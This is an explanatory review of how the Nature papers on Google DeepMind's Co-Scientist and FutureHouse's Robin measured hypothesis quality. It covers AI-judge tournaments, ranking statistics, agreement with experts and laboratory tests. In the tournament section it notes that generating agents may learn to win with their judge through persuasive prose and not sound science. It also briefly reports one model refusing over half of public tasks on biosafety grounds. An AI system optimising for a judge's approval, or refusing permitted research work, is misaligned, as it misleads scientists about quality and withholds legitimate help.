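# How the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in Nature measured the quality of AI hypotheses

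## The two systems and the tests their authors ran

Co-Scientist and Robin are artificial-intelligence systems that propose scientific hypotheses. Google DeepMind built Co-Scientist, and FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin. *Nature* published a paper on each system on 19 May 2026. A hypothesis here is a proposed explanation or treatment that is specific enough to test, such as "this drug will make these cells clear more debris". Both systems use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Both are also multi-agent systems, in which several instances of a model take on different roles in the same task.

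Language models produce hypotheses easily, but finding out which ones are good is hard. *Co-Scientist* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of its paper, reports that the system can explore thousands of research directions. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate answer immediately and with almost no effort. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it answers only part of the question. Both teams therefore tested a small number of hypotheses in the laboratory and relied on cheaper evidence for the rest, such as assessments by another AI model or a human expert.

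### How Co-Scientist works

Co-Scientist runs on Gemini 2.0, a Google language model. A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Looking for new uses for existing drugs is called drug repurposing.

A supervisor agent splits the goal into tasks and passes them to six specialised agents, which Google DeepMind sorts into generate, debate and evolve phases. The generation agent drafts hypotheses from the scientific literature, and the proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search does not keep returning to the same idea. The reflection agent then checks each draft for correctness, quality and novelty, as a peer reviewer would. The ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate. The wins and losses give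 each hypothesis an Elo rating, a type of score first used for chess players. The evolution agent rewrites and combines the leading hypotheses, and the new versions also enter the tournament. Finally, the meta-review agent collects the findings from the debates, passes them to the other agents and writes the proposal that the scientist reads.

The company says most of the computing goes into checking. The system searches the web and specialised databases, including ChEMBL for drug-like molecules and UniProt for proteins. The tournament decides which ideas survive, so a rising Elo rating shows first of all that the ideas are improving by the standard the system uses to select them.

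### How Robin works

Robin needs less input than Co-Scientist, only the name of a disease, and it also analyzes laboratory data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced the system in *Robin*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), and applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a major cause of blindness.

In Robin, OpenAI's o4-mini writes the hypotheses. It first drafts general questions about the disease, and a literature-search agent named Crow answers them. From these answers, Robin lists ten mechanisms that might cause the disease and, for each, a test on cells that could show whether a drug helps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then acts as the AI judge, deciding which of two proposals is better, and the winning test becomes the plan. For dry AMD, this stage drew on 151 papers and ended with a proposal to look for drugs that increase phagocytosis, the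 process by which retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells swallow debris shed by the eye's light-sensing cells.

Robin next searched about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. A second search agent, Falcon, wrote a long report on each drug, and the AI judge compared the reports in pairs. A Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each candidate's strength from pairwise results, ranked the drugs. The FutureHouse researchers then picked the top five candidates, ran the experiment by hand and uploaded the measurements.

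An agent named Finch analysed the results by writing and running code. Its conclusions can change from run to run because the analysis requires judgements, such as which readings are healthy single cells and which are clumps or debris. Robin can therefore launch ten separate analyses and look for the consensus. It then suggests follow-up experiments and a new list of drugs, and the cycle repeats.

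How much of this should be called an "agent" is debatable. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that Robin almost always called its tools in the same order, so they rewrote it as a fixed script. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that do science, King (2026) puts both systems in the same class and lists the same main limitations for each: neither can fully automate physical experiments, and both are prone to the false statements that language models produce.

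### Five criteria and no single yardstick

Co-Scientist's designers gave it five default criteria for a hypothesis:

- Alignment with the goal: it answers the question the scientist asked, within the limits the scientist set.
- Plausibility: it has no obvious flaws, and it justifies any conflict with established knowledge.
- Novelty: it goes beyond a summary of what others have published.
- Testability: a feasible experiment could count for or against it.
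- Safety: it does not help anyone do harmful or unethical research.

Each of these calls for a different kind of evidence. The person who set the goal can best judge whether a hypothesis aligns with it. Judging novelty requires a literature search, and a single overlooked paper can show that the hypothesis isn't new. Judging testability requires knowing what a laboratory can do this year with the cells and equipment it has. The risk of misuse needs a separate assessment because a dangerous hypothesis may be correct. A successful experiment doesn't establish all of these qualities. For example, a drug that doctors already prescribe for the disease would pass the laboratory test but fail on novelty.

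Some of the criteria also conflict. The more published evidence supports an idea, the more plausible it is and the less likely it is to be new. The rating instructions in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) define a novel hypothesis as one that introduces unseen ideas, and a probable one as intuitive in the light of existing knowledge. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much weight to give each. Ghareeb and colleagues instructed Robin's judge to put the strength of existing evidence first and novelty last, and to count novelty only where the science is plausible and the safety outlook reasonable. A high rank from that judge therefore mainly indicates good support in the literature. In the same instructions, "safety" refers to the risk a drug poses to patients, which differs from its meaning in Co-Scientist's fifth criterion.

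Co-Scientist's five criteria do not include importance. A hypothesis can be new, plausible and easy to test, but still not worth pursuing. *Mechanist* (2026), a paper on a later hypothesis-generating system, scores impact separately from novelty and testability. Co-Scientist's criteria also leave out truth, because nobody knows whether a hypothesis is true when it is written. They use plausibility instead, but a fluent language model is good at sounding plausible. King asks for systems whose hypotheses have a quality "determined by experiment rather than rhetorical plausibility", which tests without experiments cannot provide.

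### Which team ran which test

The Co-Scientist team ran five kinds of evaluation, while the Robin team ran two and part of a third.

| Test | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| AI judging | Yes: a tournament of paired hypotheses, scored with Elo ratings | Yes: Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model ranks them |
| Comparison with other models | Yes: other leading language models, and also experts' own answers | None in the preprint |
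| Expert rating | Yes: experts rated novelty and potential impact | In part: experts chose between pairs of drug hypotheses, which the team used to write the judge's instructions and to check its choices |
| Laboratory experiment | Yes: drugs on leukaemia cells, and drug targets for liver fibrosis | Yes: two rounds of drugs on RPE cells, and one experiment on gene activity |
| Comparison with an unpublished finding | Yes: a mechanism behind antimicrobial resistance | None |

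The last row refers to a test by researchers who study how bacteria become resistant to drugs. They gave Co-Scientist a question they had already answered by experiment and compared its hypotheses with their result. They had not yet published the result, so the system could not simply have looked it up, but this is a single case.

The Robin preprint doesn't compare Robin with another model, so readers can't tell from it whether Robin's agents found better drugs than o4-mini would have named in reply to one plain question. The output that a system's results are compared with is called a *baseline*. If six in ten of a system's drugs work, that is impressive when an experienced pharmacologist's picks work one time in ten, but not when they work seven times in ten.

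An *experimental control* serves the same purpose in a lab experiment. It is a sample treated like the others, but without the thing being tested. The FutureHouse team gave its control cells only DMSO, a common solvent for drugs, so that any difference would come from the drug and not the solvent. The team also used a positive control, which is a treatment that researchers expect to work, to show that the test could detect an effect. Their positive control was a protein named MFGE8.

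*Blinding* means that the people who rate or measure something do not know which version they are assessing. An expert who knows that a hypothesis came from a famous company's new system may rate it higher or lower for that reason. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026), a trade-press report on the published papers, describes Co-Scientist's comparisons with experts and other models as blinded.

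The *hit rate* is the share of tested hypotheses that gave a positive result. Robin's first list had 30 drugs, and the researchers tested only the five that an AI judge had ranked highest, so a hit rate from that round gives no information about the other 25.

Small samples also make hit rates imprecise. A *confidence interval* shows how imprecise by giving the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If three out of five drugs work, the hit rate is 60%, but the 95% interval (by the standard Wilson method) runs from about 23% to 88%. If 60 out of 100 work, the hit rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%. Most of the laboratory work on these two systems had sample sizes much closer to five than to 100.

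All the drug experiments were *in vitro*, done on cells or tissue in the laboratory and not in animals or people. They therefore couldn't show how a patient's liver would break a drug down or whether the drug would harm other organs. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's press release, both sets of authors note that their treatments would still need preclinical work and clinical trials.

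### From preprint to publication

Google's team posted its preprint in February 2025. FutureHouse announced Robin on 20 May 2025, and Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) reported in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the work took two and a half months from first idea to submitted paper. Peer review and publication took another year. Nature published the articles online on 19 May 2026 and in its print issue of 9 July. They were the issue's cover story, according to *発見を導く経路*, Nature's Japanese-language note on the issue.

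Both papers changed before publication. The Co-Scientist paper added combination therapies for AML to its single drugs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review that covers the published version, describes tests of synergistic combinations, which are pairs of drugs whose joint effect is greater than expected from their separate effects. These tests also used cell lines, and human experts guided the work and prioritized the experiments.

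Robin's preprint relied on ARPE-19, a lab-grown line of human retinal cells. In an update to their announcement, Rodriques and colleagues report that the *Nature* version includes validation in primary human RPE cells, which come from donated tissue and usually behave more like cells in the eye. The update also highlights KL001, an experimental compound that nobody has used in humans. Robin proposed that it could increase phagocytosis by acting on the cells' daily rhythm, a mechanism that no one had suggested before, as far as the team knows. The preprint's table of tested drugs already includes KL001, at 50 micromolar, but the text of the results does not discuss it.

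The published Robin paper also adds an estimate of time saved, which the preprint lacks. According to the estimate, as quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, the system cuts the thinking work of one discovery cycle from roughly 900 human hours to less than two. This figure does not measure whether a hypothesis is good.

Some figures also differ between the preprint and the published article. The preprint reports that the drug ripasudil raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the control in Finch's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the second-round data. The trade-press report quotes 1.89-fold from the published article. The following sections therefore take their detailed figures for both systems from the 2025 preprints, except where the text names the published version.

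Nature Asia still lists the same models, Gemini 2.0 for Co-Scientist and o4-mini and Claude 3.7 for Robin. All three date from the first months of 2025 or earlier, and by December 2026 they are several generations old. In August 2026 *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) was already testing Gemini 4, and *Mechanist* used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge. Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026), a short summary of a news report, describes an extended version of Co-Scientist that plans experiments, operates laboratory equipment and drafts papers. The results in *Nature* describe two systems built on early-2025 models, so they are a poor guide to how good an AI system's hypotheses are now. The methods of measurement are much less dated, and the same questions about judges, baselines and small samples apply to newer systems.

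## How AI judges ranked the hypotheses

Co-Scientist and Robin both use an AI judge for the initial selection. The judge compares hypotheses in pairs, and its choices are combined into a ranking. Scientists mostly look at the top of the list, so they will probably miss a good idea that the judge ranks near the bottom. Google's researchers checked their ranking against exam questions, and FutureHouse's researchers checked theirs against human experts.

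### Co-Scientist's tournament

A new hypothesis enters Co-Scientist's tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. Gemini compares top-ranked hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates of several turns and picks a winner from each pair. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single comparison without a debate, which saves computing for the ideas that might reach the scientist. Google DeepMind still describes an Elo-based tournament with debates in its May 2026 announcement, so this part of the design remained in the year between preprint and publication.

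Elo ratings rest on a prediction. Before a match, the gap between the two ratings gives the score that each side should expect, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. *ReviewerToo* (2025), a paper on AI peer review that uses Elo ratings to compare reviewers, gives the formula in its usual form:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A has 1400 points and B has 1200, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76, so A should win about 76% of the time. After the match, the rating moves towards the result:

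New rating of A = old rating of A + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K limits how much one match can change a rating. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, A gains about 8 points for beating B and loses about 24 if B wins. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Every hypothesis starts at 1200, and each match moves points from the loser to the winner, so the average rating stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. If every hypothesis in a tournament is poor, the least poor one still gets a high rating. The top rating can also rise just because the system adds weaker hypotheses for the leaders to beat. A rating of 1400 in a tournament on leukaemia isn't comparable with 1400 in one on liver disease, because the two groups of hypotheses never competed against each other.

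Google DeepMind writes that the tournament draws on principles from AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its programs for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II. Unlike a game of Go, where the rules determine the winner, a debate about a leukaemia drug is decided only by the model. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper on a system that designs experiments, describes Co-Scientist's search as optimisation against "an internal LLM-judge fitness", with the laboratory work outside the optimisation loop.

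The agents that write new hypotheses receive the lessons of each debate, so they get better at writing hypotheses that win. This is what a user would want if hypotheses win because the science is sound, but if they win because of confident prose or a familiar mechanism, the agents will come to favor those traits.

### Robin's ranking

For each pair of hypotheses, Robin's judge writes an analysis and names a winner, without a debate. If the list has 25 hypotheses or fewer, the judge compares every possible pair, which is at most 300. For longer lists, Robin draws 300 pairs at random. The 30 drug candidates for dry AMD make 435 possible pairs, so the judge compared at most 69% of them, and each drug was in 20 comparisons on average.

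With an incomplete schedule, a simple count of wins would be unfair, since some drugs draw easier opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each candidate a positive number, its strength, and assumes:

Probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual results most likely. Suppose A beat B in three of four comparisons, B beat C in two of three, and A was never compared with C. The best-fitting strengths are 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. They give A a 75% chance of beating B and B a two-in-three chance of beating C, which matches the results. They also give A a six-in-seven chance of beating C.

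Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same formula for the probability that one candidate beats another, if you set a candidate's Bradley-Terry strength to 10^(rating/400). Elo updates the ratings after every match, so the order of the matches affects the final numbers, while Bradley-Terry fits all the results at once. Elo suits Co-Scientist, where new hypotheses keep arriving, and Bradley-Terry suits Robin's fixed list.

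Both methods assume that one number can describe how good a hypothesis is. A judge could reasonably pick drug A over drug B for its safety record, B over C for its stronger evidence, and C over A because C reaches the eye more easily. From those three results alone, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three drugs the same strength, so readers of the ranking will think the drugs are equally good and miss that each has a different advantage.

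### Co-Scientist's ratings on questions with known answers

To test whether higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct, the Co-Scientist team used GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with known answers. Co-Scientist produced competing answers to each question and rated them. The team grouped the answers into buckets 50 rating points wide and calculated the share of correct answers in each. For comparison, it also generated 32 answers to each question with plain Gemini 2.0.

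Answers with higher ratings were correct more often. When the team took only the top-rated answer to each question, 78.4% were correct.

So the rating has some connection with correctness, but it is harder to tell how much of the 78.4% comes from the judging, because the figure also depends on how good the answers were. If Gemini gets a question right in 30 tries out of 32, almost any way of choosing will pick a correct answer. Questions on which the answers disagree are more informative. A useful test would be whether the tournament finds the right answer to those questions more often than a random draw from the same answers, or than a majority vote, which takes little compute and works well on multiple-choice questions.

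Even a perfect score on GPQA would not guarantee good judgements in open research. Experts already know the answers to GPQA questions, and most of the facts needed to reach them are in the literature that Gemini learned from. The judge can often identify the right answer because it could have worked it out. Nobody knows yet whether a new hypothesis is right. Co-Scientist also uses the same model to write and judge hypotheses, so a mistaken belief in the literature will probably affect both the hypotheses and their rankings.

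A debate can expose a wrong exam answer because the answer usually contains an error, such as a dropped factor or a misremembered reaction. But a hypothesis about a drug may be wrong even when its reasoning is sound and the papers it cites are real, because the cells don't respond to the drug.

GPQA also measures only correctness, so a high score on it is no evidence that the tournament selects novel ideas. A surprising hypothesis could well lose a debate because it is surprising.

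### Robin's judge and the experts

FutureHouse used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, to turn the experts' pairwise choices into instructions for the judge. Ghareeb and colleagues report that an average of 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, more than double the number expected from random selection.

How impressive this overlap is depends on the number of hypotheses in the pool, which the preprint omits. Two random top tens from a pool of N hypotheses share 100/N names on average. For a pool of 30, that is 3.3, and 7.25 is 2.2 times as many. For 7.25 to be at least double the chance overlap, the pool must have had at least 28 hypotheses, which fits the 30 drugs on Robin's list. Luck is a poor explanation for the overlap, because two random lists from a pool of 30 would share seven or more names only about once in 200 tries.

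A bigger worry is that the test may be circular. The experts' choices shaped the judge's instructions, and Ghareeb and colleagues do not say whether they measured agreement on separate comparisons. If they used the same comparisons for both, the 7.25 mostly shows that Gemini summarised the experts' preferences well. But the instructions consist of general criteria and name no drugs, so the judge couldn't simply repeat the experts' choices from them. The agreement seems likely to be somewhat inflated but still informative. A cleaner test would use half of the comparisons to write the instructions and the other half to measure agreement, or would try the judge on a new disease. Robin proposed drugs for ten more diseases, from coeliac disease to glaucoma, so there was material for the second option.

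The top ten is also twice as long as the list of drugs FutureHouse tested in the first round. A judge's top ten could share seven names with the experts' top ten while ranking the experts' favourites sixth to tenth.

The team's second check was whether the judge and the experts made the same choice when they saw an identical pair again. The judge did so in 88% of cases and the experts in 61%, not far above the 50% expected from random choices. Suppose an expert leans one way on each pair and chooses that way with a fixed probability. That probability would have to be about 73% for the expert to repeat 61% of choices. Even a judge that always picked the option the expert leaned toward would then match only about 73% of the experts' individual choices. Expert inconsistency puts a ceiling of this kind on any figure for agreement between an AI judge and experts.

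A consistent judge can still be wrong, however. A judge that always chose the longer report would repeat its choices 100% of the time, as would one that always chose the first report, provided the order stayed the same. Language models often do change their choice when the order changes. *ReviewerToo* shuffles the order of each pair and removes names and formatting that might reveal the source. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, show every pair in both orders and mark the answer as wrong if it changes. Ghareeb and colleagues mention neither approach, so some of the 88% consistency may come from a stable bias unrelated to pharmacology.

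### Agreement with experts in other studies

Other teams have since compared AI judges with experts and found anything from near-perfect agreement to none. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the judges had to decide.

AI judges do about as well as people on narrow, well-defined questions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared AI judges with five experts on labels such as whether a proposed law was valid. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.77 and 0.84, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with one another about as much.

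The quality of open-ended ideas is harder to judge, for people as well as AI. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be perfect agreement in pattern, 0 none). The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts' scores, and the paper concludes that they are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment. That is slightly generous, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's and so is easier to match. A third expert of the same kind should have a correlation of about 0.63 with that average. The AI judges did a bit worse than that, which is still pretty good given how cheap they are.

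Two other studies found that AI judges agreed fairly well with people, but both were small. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the judge matched individual experts' choices 68% of the time (95% interval, 54% to 80%), while the experts matched one another 58% of the time. That study used ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts per pair. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), the AI judge agreed with two human annotators in roughly three quarters of 60 comparisons, both for originality and for likely impact.

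AI judges seem to agree with experts less in biomedicine, the field that matters for Co-Scientist and Robin, than in other fields. *Before the Action* (2026) had experts and an AI judge make 1,500 pairwise comparisons of hypotheses, then compared the two resulting leaderboards. The leaderboards put about 95% of pairs of competitors in the same order across all fields, but closer to three quarters in biomedical science. A leaderboard is also an easy case, because each competitor's place depends on many comparisons and the judge's mistakes partly cancel out. Robin has to rank individual drugs, where there is much less averaging.

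Agreement also depends on which quality the judge assesses. On a sample of only 15 hypotheses, *HypER* (2025) found moderate correlations between an AI judge and experts for clarity and impact, both above 0.5, and almost none for feasibility. The paper suggests that language models may favour fluent writing over scientific plausibility. If that holds more widely, it is a problem for rankings meant to choose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory, because those hypotheses must first be feasible.

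The largest study by far is also the most negative. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on AI hypotheses derived from the scientists' own recent papers. They then gave the same instructions to three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the literature. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The judges scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores barely helped. On pairs of hypotheses, the o4-mini judge agreed with the scientists 43% of the time on novelty, 41% on feasibility and 55% on the probability of being true.

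These models date from about the same time as the ones inside Co-Scientist and Robin, so the result raises doubts about the rankings in both. However, Bao and colleagues had each judge score the two hypotheses separately and then compared the scores, which can't separate the hypotheses if the judge gives both the same score. Co-Scientist and Robin avoid this problem by showing the judge both hypotheses at once and making it choose. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such direct comparisons identify high-impact papers better than ratings do, but that the selected papers covered less novel topics and represented institutions less evenly. A tournament may therefore filter hypotheses better than separate scores do, but still favour familiar ideas.

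Training helps a lot. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings, and the biology version agreed with scientists on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. By comparison, they found that two conference reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61% of the time. So models can learn scientific taste from enough examples. Robin's judge was given a page or two of instructions and no such training.

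Another problem is self-preference, the tendency of some models to favour text from their own family. *IdeaScientist* measured this bias and chose a Qwen model as its main judge partly because the bias was negligible there. Robin avoids the obvious form of self-preference because Anthropic's model judges what OpenAI's model wrote. In Co-Scientist, Gemini judges hypotheses written by Gemini. This does little harm inside the tournament, where all the hypotheses come from the same model family, but it matters a good deal when the same kind of rating is used to compare Co-Scientist with rival models.

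### Predicting what the experiment will show

Agreement with experts doesn't establish that an AI judge ranks hypotheses correctly, because experts often can't tell which hypotheses are true. Wen and colleagues took pairs of published ideas in AI research and asked which idea in each pair had worked better in experiments. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, so a judge that always agreed with their vote would also have done no better than chance.

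Ordinary language models did no better. GPT-4.1 got about 52% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was in the same range. A model had to judge each pair correctly in both orders, so guessing separately for each order would score only 25%. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, GPT-4.1 reached 77%. On the specialists' 45 pairs, the full system with its literature search scored 64.4%, but with so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%. The trained system also got 63.6% on a set of unpublished ideas, where it couldn't have seen the results. All these tests concern AI research, where thousands of papers report comparable scores that a model can learn from, and few questions in cell biology have such a record.

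*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and human experts on 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts about 20%. The experts, however, could tell which of their answers to trust. They were right about 80% of the time when they said an outcome was easy to predict without doing the experiment, and about 5% when they said it was hard. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. An expert with a poor overall score can therefore still be worth asking. A 200-point Elo lead does not show that an AI judge can tell which of its rankings to trust.

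Newer models do better. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave current AI agents descriptions of real laboratory experiments and asked them to rank the candidates by a result the agents could not see. The task resembles that of Robin's judge, except that each agent had up to eight hours, web access and a graphics processor for simulations. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an average rank correlation of 0.478, though it refused more than half of the public tasks on biological-safety grounds. Across all the models, the typical run put 64% of pairs in the right order. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, whose results the agents could not have memorized or found online, twelve of the thirteen set-ups beat random ranking.

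In the same study, the agents' rankings agreed with one another much more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), so the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Adding more such judges to an AI tournament, or more debates between copies of one model, would make its ranking more stable but not much more accurate. The study also found that GPT-6 Astra ran nearly five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium one and scored no higher. This bears on Co-Scientist because its design depends on the idea that more computing yields better hypotheses.

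Even so, a weak judge is worth having when experiments are expensive. Suppose that six of Robin's 30 drugs would work, and that the judge's scores correlate with the true results at 0.4, about the level of the typical run in *Science Prediction Universe*. If scores and results both follow bell curves, testing the judge's top five drugs would find about two that work, compared with about one if the five were picked at random, but would miss the other four.

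The figure of 0.4 may not be close to right for drugs on retinal cells, because scores can differ widely even between similar ranking tasks. When Tu and colleagues asked for a ranking of battery electrolytes by conductivity, every set-up scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they asked for a ranking of the same kind of electrolytes by the voltage range they can withstand, scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07. To learn how well Robin's judge ranks drugs for phagocytosis, FutureHouse would have had to test some of the drugs that the judge ranked lowest.

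## Comparisons with other AI models and with experts' own guesses

The Co-Scientist team entered answers from five rival models and from human experts in the system's tournament, because a high rating among its own hypotheses doesn't show that Co-Scientist is better than an ordinary chatbot. Co-Scientist got higher Elo ratings than the models and the experts, but those ratings came from its own tournament. The team also checked whether ratings rose as the system did more computing.

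### Ratings on 203 research goals

To study the effect of more computing, the team split Co-Scientist's output on 203 research goals into ten successive periods and tracked the best Elo rating and the average of the ten highest. Both rose from the early periods to the late ones.

The rise covers too many goals to be the result of one lucky topic. It shows that Gemini, acting as the judge, tends to rate Co-Scientist's output from late in a run above its output from early on. A system that kept repeating the same ideas without improving them would produce no such trend.

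But because the agents learn from earlier debates, ratings would rise whether the agents were producing better biology or only learning which arguments win with this judge. The ratings are also relative, with no fixed standard, so a hypothesis in the tenth bucket may be only a better-argued version of a mistake in the first.

Human judgments can serve as a fixed point of comparison. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a later AI scientist, from the company Edison Scientific, that analyses a dataset in repeated cycles. Scientists who collaborated on the project reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to 20, the most the team tried. They were rating results in their own projects, so they may have been generous, but the system had not spent the whole run adapting to their ratings.

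### Fifteen goals from seven experts

Seven biomedical experts set 15 open research goals in their own fields and wrote a "best guess" at the answer to each. Co-Scientist was compared with these experts and with Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, and DeepSeek R1. Its Elo ratings rose during the run and ended above those of the models and the experts. The experts' guesses also gained Elo when the system refined them. In Google's own summary of the work, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) write that the "self-rated quality" of the results came to surpass "models and unassisted human experts".

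Co-Scientist's comparison with o1 is self-rated. By the end of a run, its hypotheses have been through many rounds of feedback from its judge. The same kind of judge then compares them with an answer from o1, which got no feedback. The feedback may well have made the hypotheses better, but this comparison is a bad way to find out, because the feedback could also have fitted them to the judge's preferences.

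The Co-Scientist team warns that the rating may favour traits that scientists do not value, and Google notes in its summary that the rating "is not based on an independent ground truth".

Self-preference is a weaker objection here because two of the five competing models are also Gemini models, so a judge that favored Gemini's prose would have helped them too. The competing models did not, however, have the feedback.

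Co-Scientist also enters many hypotheses, whereas an expert's best guess is a single entry, and this difference alone can produce a rating gap. Suppose the judge decided every match by tossing a coin. With the Elo constant K at 32, the ratings would eventually form a bell curve around 1200, with a standard deviation of about 54 points. A single guess would average 1200, while the best of 100 hypotheses would reach about 1335. The Elo formula would give that hypothesis a 69% chance of beating the guess, even though its lead came entirely from luck. The real judge does better than a coin, so this effect can't explain the whole gap between a system's best entry and a single competitor, but some of the gap always comes from picking the maximum.

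Fifteen goals is also a small sample. If two systems are equally good and no goal ends in a tie, a given one of them will still win nine or more of the 15 about 30% of the time, and 12 or more about 2% of the time. Fifteen goals can therefore provide good evidence of a large, consistent lead but not of a narrow one. This matters most for comparisons with newer reasoning models, which the Co-Scientist team says were competitive while using far less computing.

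The comparison with experts is the weakest part. Before proposing a project, a researcher will normally read for weeks, argue with colleagues, look at unpublished data from the lab and throw away several ideas. A best guess is what the researcher would say before doing any of that, whereas Co-Scientist had hours of computing and a literature search. Beating the guess shows, at most, that Co-Scientist's judge prefers the result of a long machine search to a person's starting point.

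The gain from refining the experts' guesses has a similar problem. Refinement can correct the science, but it can also add references, a mechanism and a list of experiments without changing the idea. An AI judge may score the result higher in either case. The expert who wrote the guess could quite easily tell which had happened. The team could have shown each expert the original and refined versions, cut to the same length, and asked which one they would rather spend a year on.

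### Four other AI judges

As a check, the team had four AI judges outside the system evaluate the output, and three preferred Co-Scientist's. Hypotheses that won only because of a quirk in the tournament's judge would probably have done less well with other judges, so the crudest form of the circularity objection is less likely to hold.

Using four AI judges does much less to address the broader worry that language models share preferences that scientists lack. Tu and colleagues found that AI agents tend to make the same mistakes, so four AI judges are far from four independent opinions. Adding judges also doesn't increase the number of research goals or equalize the computing used for each answer.

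Presentation may sway a judge outside the system as much as one inside it. Tiago Costa, a biologist at Imperial College London who tested Co-Scientist, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* that it produces a comprehensive report with references and the names of notable scientists in the field. The other systems he tried gave less. A judge that favors thoroughness will prefer the Co-Scientist report regardless of how it rates the underlying idea.

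Later teams have kept the generator and the judge further apart. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a study of a multi-agent hypothesis generator, the judges work only after generation has ended and send nothing back to the agents. The study also repeats its main judgements with three different models, though two of them are versions of Claude, which also writes the hypotheses. In *Reconstruction* (2026), a model may not score its own hypotheses. The systems see only the bibliography that was available before a real paper appeared, and the judge compares their hypotheses with that paper's title and abstract. The comparison prevents a system from scoring well just by matching the judge's preferences, but it measures whether the system can recover an idea somebody already had, not whether it can produce a good new one.

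### One question with a known answer

Co-Scientist has been compared with other AI models once on a question that an experiment had already answered. Costa, José Penadés and their colleagues had worked out how a type of mobile DNA called a cf-PICI gets into many species of bacteria. It builds a protein shell around its DNA and borrows tails from different viruses, each of which fits different bacteria. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Co-Scientist and other language models, in which Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched this unpublished mechanism. The other models missed it, according to Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*.

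In this comparison, the right answer came from laboratory experiments, so the scoring didn't favor Co-Scientist. Penadés says the other models got the same input. One made the sensible proposal that the element uses a tail able to inject DNA into several species, but this would apply equally to other mobile elements, so it didn't answer the question. The researchers tried the models again after posting their experimental results online. Penadés recalls that in one case the model found the preprint and still gave the wrong answer.

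This is better evidence than the Elo comparison, but it covers only one question. The researchers knew the answer when they read the outputs, and the difference in format would have made it hard to hide which system had written each one. They also had to judge how closely an output had to match the answer to count as correct. Penadés says that Co-Scientist proposed the conclusion without the steps that lead to it, and that it replied badly when the team pressed it on how the particles form. A strict marker might have given it only partial credit. The test didn't equalise computing, so it doesn't show whether the multi-agent design found the answer or whether Gemini would have found it with a few hundred tries.

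### Matching the computing

An equal-compute comparison deals with that last problem by separating the benefit of the agents from the benefit of using more compute. The researcher gives the plain model as much compute as the multi-agent system and lets it use that compute more simply, such as by thinking for longer or writing many independent answers. Any remaining lead is evidence for the multi-agent design.

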